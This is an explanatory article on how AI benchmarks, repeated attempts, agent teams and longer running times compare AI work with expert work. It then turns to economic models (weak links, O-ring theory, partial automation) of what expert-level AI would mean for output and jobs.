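METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. The improvement from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is evidence against a permanent ceiling. But two verbal grades are not enough to tell whether progress is slower than in programming or is slowing down.

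### Work that professionals grade

Other tests use tasks from real jobs. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work and completed each one. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the AI's version with the human one, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called it a tie.

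Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first round, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Because ties are counted along with wins, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If a tenth of the comparisons end in ties, for example, two equally good workers will each win or tie 55%. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore slightly below the professionals, while GPT-5.2 was probably above them.

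The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do. According to El País, researchers collected 240 of these jobs and kept the client's instructions, the necessary files and the finished product the client accepted. An agent receives the same instructions and files, and evaluators judge whether its product meets the required standard. When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded in 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 41.25% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 21.25%.

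A difference of 48 projects between two models from the same company is far too large to be chance. It also shows how quickly a result for "current AI" can go out of date. A test of only Opus 5.5, released in September, would have put AI's success rate at about half of what Fable 5.2 achieved in November.

Scores are much lower on GDPx, a test of professional work that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026. The best score was 12%, and the score in law was zero.

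### How the same models pass one test and fail another

In autumn 2025, the best model came close to matching professionals on GDPval, while the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Part of the difference is that the freelance projects were longer, taking people about 29 hours on average, four times as long as the GDPval tasks. If a model succeeds on half of seven-hour tasks, its chance of success at 29 hours is 19% on METR's curve with a slope of 1 and 6% under Ord's constant-hazard model. Both are higher than 2.5%, so length probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

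The kind of work matters too. Many freelance projects call for animation, architectural drawings or other products that an agent can check only by looking or listening. METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons outside software, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

The largest difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index may be how they define success. GDPval compares a model's work with that of a professional, who also makes mistakes. The Remote Labor Index measures whether the work meets a standard. Suppose a job has 30 requirements, and both the model and a professional meet each one with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. They would do equally well in blind comparisons. But if the client accepted the work only when it met every requirement,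 each would succeed 21% of the time.

The freelancers' score is 100% by construction, because the index includes only work that clients accepted. If researchers gave the same instructions to new freelancers, some would probably fail, so the true expert baseline is probably lower.

An all-or-nothing standard also changes the shape of the capability curve. If each job has 30 requirements, a worker who meets 90% of them on average completes only 4% of jobs without a fault. That share rises to 21% at 95%, 50% at 97.7%, and 74% at 99%. Progress that looks slow on a test of separate requirements can therefore look like a sudden jump in the number of acceptable jobs, much as small gains in accuracy per step produce large gains in task length.

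On this model, the rise in the best Remote Labor Index score from 2.5% to 41.25% means that the share of requirements met rose from about 88% to 97%, so the error rate fell to about a quarter of its earlier level. That factor is about the same for any number of requirements, as long as there are more than a few. The error rate halved twice in 13 months, or about once every six and a half months, which is close to the rate at which the odds of a right answer on GPQA Diamond doubled. The match may be a coincidence, because real requirements vary in difficulty and their failures often go together. But the calculation shows that a steep rise in scores on real projects doesn't have to mean that the underlying ability has accelerated.

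The same calculation applies to very low scores. If a legal document has 100 requirements and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, it will produce a faultless document less than 1% of the time. If only faultless documents count, a score of zero would not show whether the drafts were nearly right or useless. A lawyer could quickly correct the nearly right ones, but a client without legal training might not notice the errors.

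### Real jobs and missing context

All these tests leave out parts of ordinary work. METR compares its human testers to a new employee or a freelancer who does not know the project. Even the Remote Labor Index gives the agent finished instructions and all the necessary files at the start. In most jobs, someone first has to find out what the client wants, and the client may change her mind after seeing a draft. Lee adds that people in workplaces often disagree about whether a task was done well, or even which task needs doing.

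In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites several such differences that Kwa and colleagues had acknowledged. None of their tasks involve working or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few carry a heavy penalty for mistakes. Witkin also argues that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

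This goes too far. As METR's horizons grew roughly tenfold over 13 months, the best score on the Remote Labor Index also rose, from 2.5% to 41.25%. The index uses paid projects that METR did not choose. But Witkin is right that a horizon is not the length of job that a company can hand over to AI. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is growing.

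Whether a partly reliable agent saves work depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a job takes a freelancer ten hours, checking the agent's version takes one hour, and a version that fails is worthless. With a success rate of 41%, trying the agent first takes 6.9 hours of human work on average, since someone has to do the job by hand the other 59% of the time. At 21% it takes 8.9 hours, and at 12% it takes 9.8, which saves almost nothing. If checking takes five hours instead of one, trying the agent first takes 10.9 hours on average even at a 41% success rate, which is longer than doing the job by hand.

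## Experiments with repeated attempts, many agents and longer running time

If a model succeeds at only 5% of the jobs it tries, its operator can run it fifty times on each job and keep the best result. The operator can also have several copies work as a team, or give one copy more time. All three methods use more computing power to try to get better work from the same model. Experiments have found large gains on some tasks and none on others. The gain depends mostly on whether the model ever succeeds at the task and whether there is a way to recognise a success.

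### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each succeeds with probability p, since all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. If p is 5%, fifty attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. Applying that figure to a whole set of tasks assumes that they are all equally hard for the model. If half the tasks are impossible for the model and it has a 10% chance per attempt on the rest, it still averages 5% on single attempts, but fifty attempts solve only about 50% of the tasks, and further attempts add almost nothing.

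Much work varies in quality rather than being simply right or wrong. If the quality of the attempts follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9.

| Attempts | Tasks solved if p is 5% on all of them | Tasks solved if half are impossible | Quality of the best attempt (standard deviations above the mean) |
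|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 50% | 3.9 |

If the quality of a model's attempts follows a bell curve, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 improves the best attempt by only about 1.3 standard deviations. A model whose average attempt was better by that much would do as well with 100 attempts as the first model does with 10,000. Extra attempts help more if outstanding results are more common than a bell curve implies.

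Results from real models fall between those for the two kinds of pass-or-fail task in the table. In 2025, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on the 48 private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4. Each run solved six problems, and together they solved eight different ones. If the model had a one-in-eight chance of solving each problem on each run, two runs would have solved about eleven.

### Ten thousand attempts at a problem

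In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated attempts on a much larger scale. They generated up to 10,000 solutions for each problem in four sets of mathematics and programming problems, and up to 250 for each of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Lite. They measured pass@k, which they call coverage.

DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The best system of the time solved 43% in a single attempt, so repeated attempts let a weaker model outperform it, though the weaker model still left 44% of the problems unsolved. A 1% chance of success per attempt would usually have produced a success in 250 attempts, so the model's chance was probably below 1% for most of the unsolved problems.

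Brown and colleagues found that coverage c often follows the curve

c ≈ exp(a k^b)

where k is the number of attempts and a and b are fitted constants. A curve of this form drawn through the two SWE-bench Lite results would reach 80% only after about 24,000 attempts. That is a long way to extrapolate from 250, but it shows how quickly the returns can diminish.

Some very weak models also improved with repeated attempts. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which Brown and colleagues suspect had seen less code in training, solved none of them with 10,000 attempts.

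Repeated attempts can also save money. Five attempts per issue with the cheap DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. These models are now obsolete, but operators still face this choice between many attempts with a cheap model and a few with a better one.

### Picking out the right answer

High coverage is useful only if there is a way to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones. Software tests could do this for SWE-bench Lite. For mathematics problems without an automatic check, Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer and using a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. Taking the most common answer won't select a right answer that appears only once in a thousand attempts. On the MATH benchmark, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased the coverage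 of a small Llama model from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best of these selection methods improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

A verifier that rarely makes mistakes can still accept many wrong answers. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the model is right 5% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, the verifier accepts all 50 right answers and about 48 of the 950 wrong ones, so nearly half of the accepted answers are wrong. More attempts don't lower this share, because the numbers of right and wrong answers accepted grow in proportion. If the model is right only 1% of the time, 83% of the accepted answers are wrong.

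The problem is worse for impossible tasks. In fifty attempts at one, this verifier has a 92% chance of accepting at least one wrong answer, so the operator will usually believe that the model has solved it. On tasks the model can sometimes solve, adding a second verifier that also passes 5% of wrong answers, but errs independently of the first, would cut the share of wrong answers among those accepted from nearly half to under 5%. The second verifier would add nothing if it overlooked the same errors as the first.

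Rejecting right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. A test that rejects half of the right answers has the same effect as halving p, the chance that a single attempt is right, and more attempts can make up for it. Brown and colleagues found both kinds of fault in software tests. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same solution, so a solution might pass by chance. In the programming competition set, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct.

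The same problem arises when a judge chooses the best of many essays or designs. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, and both follow a bell curve, the chosen attempt will on average have only half the advantage shown in the table. The judge's pick from 10,000 attempts would average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and a perfect judge could match that by picking from about 23 attempts.

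### Teams of agents

Agents can also divide a task or discuss it instead of attempting it separately. Teams usually use more computing power than a single agent, so a fair comparison must give both the same budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six benchmarks. The study kept the instructions and tools the same and limited the total number of steps, so each team member got fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table gives the average scores for four of the benchmarks.

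| Benchmark | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| PlanCraft (making items in the game Minecraft) | 57% | 35% | 17% |

In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory filings while others searched elsewhere, but in PlanCraft each step depends on the one before it. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and messages between the agents used up much of the budget.

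On SWE-bench Verified, all four kinds of agent team scored 2% to 15% lower than the single agent, in relative terms. Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to lower the score once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If this holds generally, teams will help less as models approach the expert baseline.

However, the threshold is hard to separate from the type of work. The largest gain came in finance, where single agents did badly and the task divides well. In web search, single agents did even worse, yet the best kind of team gained only three percentage points. The formula Kim and colleagues fitted explains 37% of the variation in scores, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

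They also estimate that independent agents multiplied errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. This measure reflects extra work visible in the logs, while the share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. A program also merged the independent agents' answers without checking or voting, so their poor results are not evidence against combining independent attempts with a good verifier.

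*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why a team of agents might do no better than a single agent. It relies on the data processing inequality, a result showing that processing information can't increase how much it reveals about the original question. A message from one agent to another therefore can't contain more relevant information than the sender had, and usually contains less. A single agent with the same budget and access to all the information should do at least as well as the team, provided it uses that information perfectly.

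Tran and Kiela compared single agents with teams of agents on questions that require combining several facts. When both used the same amount of text for reasoning, single agents matched or beat the teams. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long context, or when the team can use more text for reasoning.

A team of agents does not always outperform a single agent, even with more computing power. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team with separate roles, such as planning and execution, did no better than one agent with the same number of model calls. Given two to three times the computing power, the team only tied the single agent, with both scoring 0.739.

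### More time for one agent

In 2024, METR compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, its set of research-engineering problems. The agents worked quickly and did better than the experts when both had little time, but they gained less from extra hours and fell behind when both had a lot. Whether the agents looked superhuman therefore depended on the time limit.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists the share of runs in METR's published logs that passed: 1% for o1-preview, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. If METR kept its original pass mark, Opus 4.6 almost always reached the average score of people who had worked for about eight hours. However, the benchmark has only seven problems, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed in 25% of its runs.

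Unlike the 2024 comparison, these pass rates do not show how scores change with the time limit. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of that comparison with 2026 models and newly recruited experts, so it is unclear whether people would still outscore the models over several days.

On the research tasks in *ResearchGym* (2026), agents made most of their gains early, and their performance typically levelled off after about nine hours. They then used much of their computing power on retries, debugging and experiments similar to ones they had already run. The study links this to agents losing track of their work as the record of it grew.

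The two agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. One considered and rejected six approaches within the first 14 hours and never revised its approach again, although 110 hours remained. An agent also ended its project seven hours early, shortly after its own automated reviewer rejected its paper again. The study suggests that agents misjudge what they can do in an hour because they learned from records of people, who work at a different speed.

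Extra time helped much more in *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write tasks for training another model. Raising the time limit from 45 to 180 minutes increased the score of an agent using Kimi K3 from 0.184 to 0.541. The tasks had to be neither too easy nor too hard for the other model, and the agent could only check this by running that model on a draft. With more time, it could test and revise drafts more often. Even the longer limit was well short of nine hours, so this result does not contradict *ResearchGym*.

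*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) also reports steady improvement with longer time limits in machine-learning engineering. But the score uses a submission selected with hindsight, so a later failure can't lower it. It is more telling that agents with different time limits performed differently after the same number of hours. This suggests that they plan for the time available by adjusting how much they explore before settling on an approach.

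### AlphaEvolve

The attempts in *Large Language Monkeys* all started from scratch, whereas AlphaEvolve, a system Google introduced in 2025, builds on its earlier attempts. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing with encrypted data, describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. Language models propose changes to programs in a database, and the evaluator runs and scores the new versions. Only the correct programs with the highest scores go back into the database for the next round.

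If the system kept only the best program, it could get stuck on one approach. To avoid this, it can develop several separate populations of programs, or keep the best programs of different lengths and complexity, so that other approaches have time to improve.

Building on partial successes can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a solution needs five improvements, and each has a 5% chance of appearing in an attempt. If every attempt starts from scratch, the chance of finding all five at once is 0.05^5, so a complete solution takes about 3.2 million attempts on average. If the evaluator can detect each improvement and the system keeps it, each takes about 20 attempts, or 100 in all.

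For mathematics, AlphaEvolve can also develop programs that search for a solution. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the evaluator gives such a program a fixed amount of time and scores the best mathematical object it finds, so a single call to an expensive language model can start a long search by ordinary code.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists applications of the method in scheduling for data centres, simplifying circuits for AI chips, training language models more efficiently and multiplying matrices. A computer can measure the results in all of these, and the paper notes that the method extends only to fields where automated evaluation is available.

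Even in those fields, the evaluator may require a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that the experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting how the system scored solutions. They often learned what they needed to specify only by looking at the results.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Unlike AlphaEvolve's evaluators, a proof checker gives little guidance until a proof is finished. It can verify an intermediate result, but it can't show whether that result brings the full proof closer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark that tests how far models get under these conditions.

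The benchmark consists of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. He included only conjectures whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs, without human help or internet access. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

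GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, at a cost of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the total solved to five. The table combines all the attempts on problems that Epoch tried more than once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
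|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | None | 0 of 172 | – |

Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. If the numbers are powers of two, as in this example, the largest is half of 2^n. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra's counterexample shows that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n.

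Astra succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts in the table, or 7%. If every attempt had had a 7% chance of success, Astra would have solved about a dozen of the 61 problems instead of five. It solved problems 74 and 126 on the first attempt. Repetition probably mattered for problems 548 and 571, where two out of three attempts failed.

The 172 failed attempts on the other 56 problems are consistent with an average success rate of anywhere from zero to about 1.7% per attempt. Fifty attempts at each problem might therefore solve anywhere from none of them to more than half. At the average cost so far of roughly $1,100 an attempt, this would cost about $3 million.

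The two solutions in the benchmark run cost about $10,000 each, counting the failures. Across all attempts, Epoch spent over $220,000, or $44,000 per solved problem. The three additional problems cost around $67,000 each to solve. These figures are only a rough guide to how returns diminish, because Epoch also paid for repeated solutions of the same problems.

A pricing error also complicates the comparison. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that their software used an older model's prices, which were about half as high as Astra's, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices. Failed attempts in the benchmark run actually cost $545 to $572. The run also disproved problem 1 for $405, but they left this out of the score because the cost exceeded the $300 limit.

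The repeated solutions give some evidence that attempts vary. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. The two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same.

Some attempts may have failed because the model found a correct argument but used up its budget before translating it into a form that the proof checker, Lean, could verify. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to prove a known result that was not yet in Lean's library.

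In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that AI attempts at Erdős problems in general succeeded only 1–2% of the time, mostly on the easier ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 harder problems as solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch had complained in September that AI companies disclose little about how they obtain such results. Without figures for the number of attempts and their cost, the increase from 5 to 17 solved problems could reflect a better model, a larger budget or both.

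### When quantity improves quality

Repeated attempts can improve a model's best answer if each attempt has some chance of success, the attempts differ from one another, and checking them takes little effort. A team of agents also needs a task that it can divide. Ten agents can read ten company reports at once, but they can't begin the last step of a calculation before one of them has done the first.

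Variety matters because a hundred attempts by the same model may all rest on the same idea. Suppose three quarters of the variance in quality comes from things that every attempt at a task shares, such as the model's understanding of the question. The best of 100 attempts would then be about 1.25 standard deviations above the average for that task, half the gain expected from independent attempts. Using different models or instructions might recover some of the lost gain.

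Checking attempts can easily cost more than making them. If an attempt costs a, checking it costs v and it succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is (a + v)/p. With attempts at $2 each, a 5% chance of success and a free automatic check, a success costs $40 on average. If an expert paid $100 an hour spends an hour checking each attempt, the average rises to $2,040, and the expert's time limits how quickly successes can be found.

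The same formula shows why better models make repetition more valuable. At a success rate of 0.01%, the $2 attempts cost $20,000 per success even if checking is free, and few operators would try. A new model that succeeded 1% of the time would still score near zero on a test that allowed one attempt, but it would cut the cost per success to $200.

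## Economic models of quantity and quality

The simplest economic model treats AI as extra workers:

effective labour = copies × speed × quality

If 1,000 copies of a model work ten times as fast as a human expert and each piece of their work is worth 90% as much, they equal 9,000 experts. At expert quality they equal 10,000, and at 110% of expert quality they equal 11,000. The value of their work doesn't jump when quality reaches the expert level, because an operator can make up for lower quality by running more copies.

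The model assumes that the copies never repeat each other's work, that they can do every step of the job, and that two mediocre results are worth as much as one good one. These assumptions are reasonable for labelling photographs or answering simple customer questions. Economists also use the model for single tasks within larger models. For example, *GATE* (2025), a model of the effects of AI automation, counts AI as extra effective labour on the tasks AI has automated. But the assumptions often fail for whole jobs, and each failure changes the value of reaching expert level.

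### Duplicated research

Two laboratories working on the same question may make the same discovery, which adds to knowledge only once. Growth models in the tradition of the economist Charles Jones therefore treat research output as proportional to S^λ, where S is the number of researchers and λ is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, nobody duplicates anyone else's work. With 1,000 times as many researchers, output rises 178-fold if λ is 0.75 and only 32-fold if λ is 0.5.

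Working faster may not cause this problem, since a researcher who works ten times as fast can remember what she has already tried. If duplication reduces only the gains from adding copies, and λ is 0.5, the 1,000 fast copies produce about 285 times as much research as one expert at 90% quality, 316 times as much at expert quality and 348 times as much at 110%. Output still doesn't jump at the expert baseline, but quality is now more valuable relative to the number of copies, since doubling quality raises output as much as quadrupling the number of copies.

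The evidence for any particular λ is weak. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the equation

new ideas per year = constant × R^λ × Q^φ

where R is the amount of resources spent on research, Q is the stock of existing ideas and φ describes how that stock affects the search for new ones. They set λ to 1 and φ to −2, which means that ideas get much harder to find as they accumulate. They did not estimate these values but took them from a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues, which compared research effort with productivity growth.

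Long-run growth alone can't determine λ. If research spending and ideas both grow at steady rates, the equation implies that ideas grow λ/(1 − φ) times as fast as spending. That ratio is one third both for λ = 1 and φ = −2 and for λ = 0.5 and φ = −0.5. With either pair, a permanent 1,000-fold increase in research would eventually raise the stock of ideas to ten times what it would otherwise have been. This would happen at different speeds, because the yearly flow of ideas would at first rise 1,000-fold with the first pair and 32-fold with the second. A sudden change in the number of researchers would therefore distinguish the pairs better than decades of steady growth.

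An estimate of λ based on people might not apply to AI. Copies of one model may all try the same ideas, which would lower λ. But they can also share complete notes on what they have tried, which would raise it.

### Steps that do not speed up

If AI can do only part of a job, the rest becomes a bottleneck. When a share f of the working time becomes s times faster, the speed of the whole job rises by a factor of

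1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

In computing, Amdahl's law describes how the parts of a job that don't get faster limit the speedup of the whole. If tasks that take 80% of the time become ten times faster, the whole job becomes about 3.6 times faster. Even if those tasks took no time at all, the job would be only five times faster, because the remaining 20% would take as long as before.

Once AI is fast, extending it to more steps raises output more than making it faster. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes 3.6 times faster. Making AI a hundred times faster on that 80% raises the overall factor to 4.8, while keeping the speed at ten but covering 90% of the work raises it to 5.3. A system just below expert level may already be fast enough but leave several steps to people. If a small improvement lets it take over those steps, output can rise sharply, whereas further improvement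 on steps it already does well adds little.

The limit of five applies only if the job always needs its steps in the same proportions. Firms can often use more of a step when it becomes cheaper. For example, if software costs almost nothing to produce, a company might write a program to avoid a meeting. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the proportions are fixed, as with one steering wheel per car. At σ = 1 or more, unlimited output of one step allows unlimited output overall. Between 0 and 1, a shortage of any step limits total output, so Jones and Tonetti call each step a weak link.

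For the case in which AI does some tasks with infinite productivity, they derive

gain in output = (1 / (1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where c is the share of total cost that those tasks used to account for. This formula leaves the work on the other tasks unchanged, so anyone whose task AI takes over adds nothing elsewhere. *GATE* considers two extreme cases, one in which workers can move freely to the remaining tasks and one in which they can't move at all. The table applies both to a job made up entirely of labour, in which AI takes over 80% of the work with infinite productivity.

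| Elasticity of substitution | Output if workers can't move | Output if workers move freely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 |

The result is five times as large when workers can move as when they can't, at every elasticity. A forecast that assumes they can't may therefore be far too low, at least after people have had time to retrain.

### Weak links in the whole economy

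Jones and Tonetti apply their formula to the American economy. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so infinite productivity in software would raise GDP by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at their preferred value, 0.3. Cognitive work that people could do remotely might account for a third of GDP. Infinite productivity there would raise GDP by 19% at σ = 0.3 (their text gives 18%) and by 50% at σ = 0.5, and would more than triple it at σ = 0.75.

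Several kinds of evidence suggest that σ is low. Most estimates of how easily machines replace labour in general fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti regard these as an upper limit for σ. Chips now have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from a peak of about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, that share would probably have grown.

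In the full model, a firm switches a task from people to machines when machines become cheaper. The two costs are equal at that moment, so the switch itself does not raise productivity. Productivity rises later because machines then improve faster than people would have. This implies that a cheap AI system can take over a task while its work is still below expert level, and that output does not jump at the switch.

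Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since then, after allowing for growth in labour and capital. In their simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

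In their central case, in which the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth explodes if a measure of feedback called Φ exceeds 1. They approximate it as

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people + x/(1 − σ)) / growth rate of the economy

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With x at 1.7%, the historical pace, Φ is about 1, and with x at 4%, the pace of the computer industry, it is about 2.

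This makes the result very sensitive to x, which is the least certain number in the study. Jones and Tonetti obtained it by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in each decade, which they call a "heroic measurement". With their calibrated Φ of 0.95, their equation for long-run growth gives 19% a year. If the true historical rate were half as high, Φ would be about 0.57 and the equation would give 1.3%.

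Critics mostly dispute how long the weak links will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between the two camps' forecasts to weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, cites a faster version of the computer scenario, with growth of 13% in 2040, but expects earlier automation to raise growth to at least 30% by then. The two sides could disagree this much even if they accepted the same σ, because a weak link holds back growth only until AI can do that task.

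Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. A computer can invert a matrix quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its dangers sooner. An AI that was superhuman only at software could not transform the economy, but someone could use it to attack the financial system.

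### When errors multiply

In the weak-link model, a machine can still make up for poor work on a task by doing more of it. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, rules this out within a single project. He named his model after the part that failed in the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of other components. The value of a project with n steps is its maximum value multiplied by

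q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is the share of the value that a worker preserves, on average, at that step. Ten steps at 95% preserve 60% of the value. Perfecting one of them raises this only to 63%, while raising all ten to 99% preserves 90%.

Small differences in quality therefore matter much more than in the effective-labour model. Suppose human experts achieve 95% quality at each of ten steps, which preserves 60% of the project's value. An AI system that does the whole project at 94% preserves 54%, and one at 96% preserves 66%. A difference of one percentage point per step changes the value of the result by about a tenth.

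Kremer's formula gives the same result whether a worker does a step perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the project otherwise, or loses 5% of the value at that step on every attempt. Repeating the whole project helps only in the first case, where a good verifier can pick out a perfect result from many attempts. In the second case, the hundredth attempt is no better than the first.

Good work at one step is also worth more when the other steps go well. Raising one step from 95% to 100% adds about 3 points to the project's value if the other nine are at 95%, but almost nothing if they are at 50%. Kremer concludes that firms will put their best people together. In a version of the model where the steps happen in order and a mistake destroys all earlier work, the best workers do the final steps. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and then he painted the face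 and hands. By the same logic, AI just below expert level should prepare drafts for an expert to finish, and AI just above that level should do the finishing.

### Automating part of a job

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's formula to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among n tasks. As Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the quality of each task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. If a machine takes over k tasks, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus effect.

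If the worker did every task equally well, output rises when the quality of the machine's work, as a share of the worker's earlier quality, is higher than

((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

The table gives this threshold for a job with ten tasks, ignoring the cost of the machine.

| Tasks the machine does | Quality at which output starts to rise (worker = 100%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 9 | 77% |
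| 10 | 100% |

An AI system well below expert level can thus be a useful assistant even if it would be useless as a replacement. The focus effect is probably weaker in practice than these thresholds suggest, because extra time doesn't improve work indefinitely. A worker already at 95% of the highest possible quality on each task can gain at most 5 points on any of them. The machine's work on its one task would then have to reach 60% of that highest quality, or 63% of the worker's own.

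The focus effect can raise wages while automation is partial, because the worker's remaining tasks determine how much the machine's work is worth. Gans and Goldfarb argue that the usual measures of exposure to AI, which add up the automatable tasks in a job, therefore overstate how many workers AI will displace. But Imas points out that automating the last task lets the firm save the whole wage, so firms have the strongest reason to invest when few human tasks remain. A commenter on the article concludes that white-collar workers will become more valuable before suddenly becoming unnecessary.

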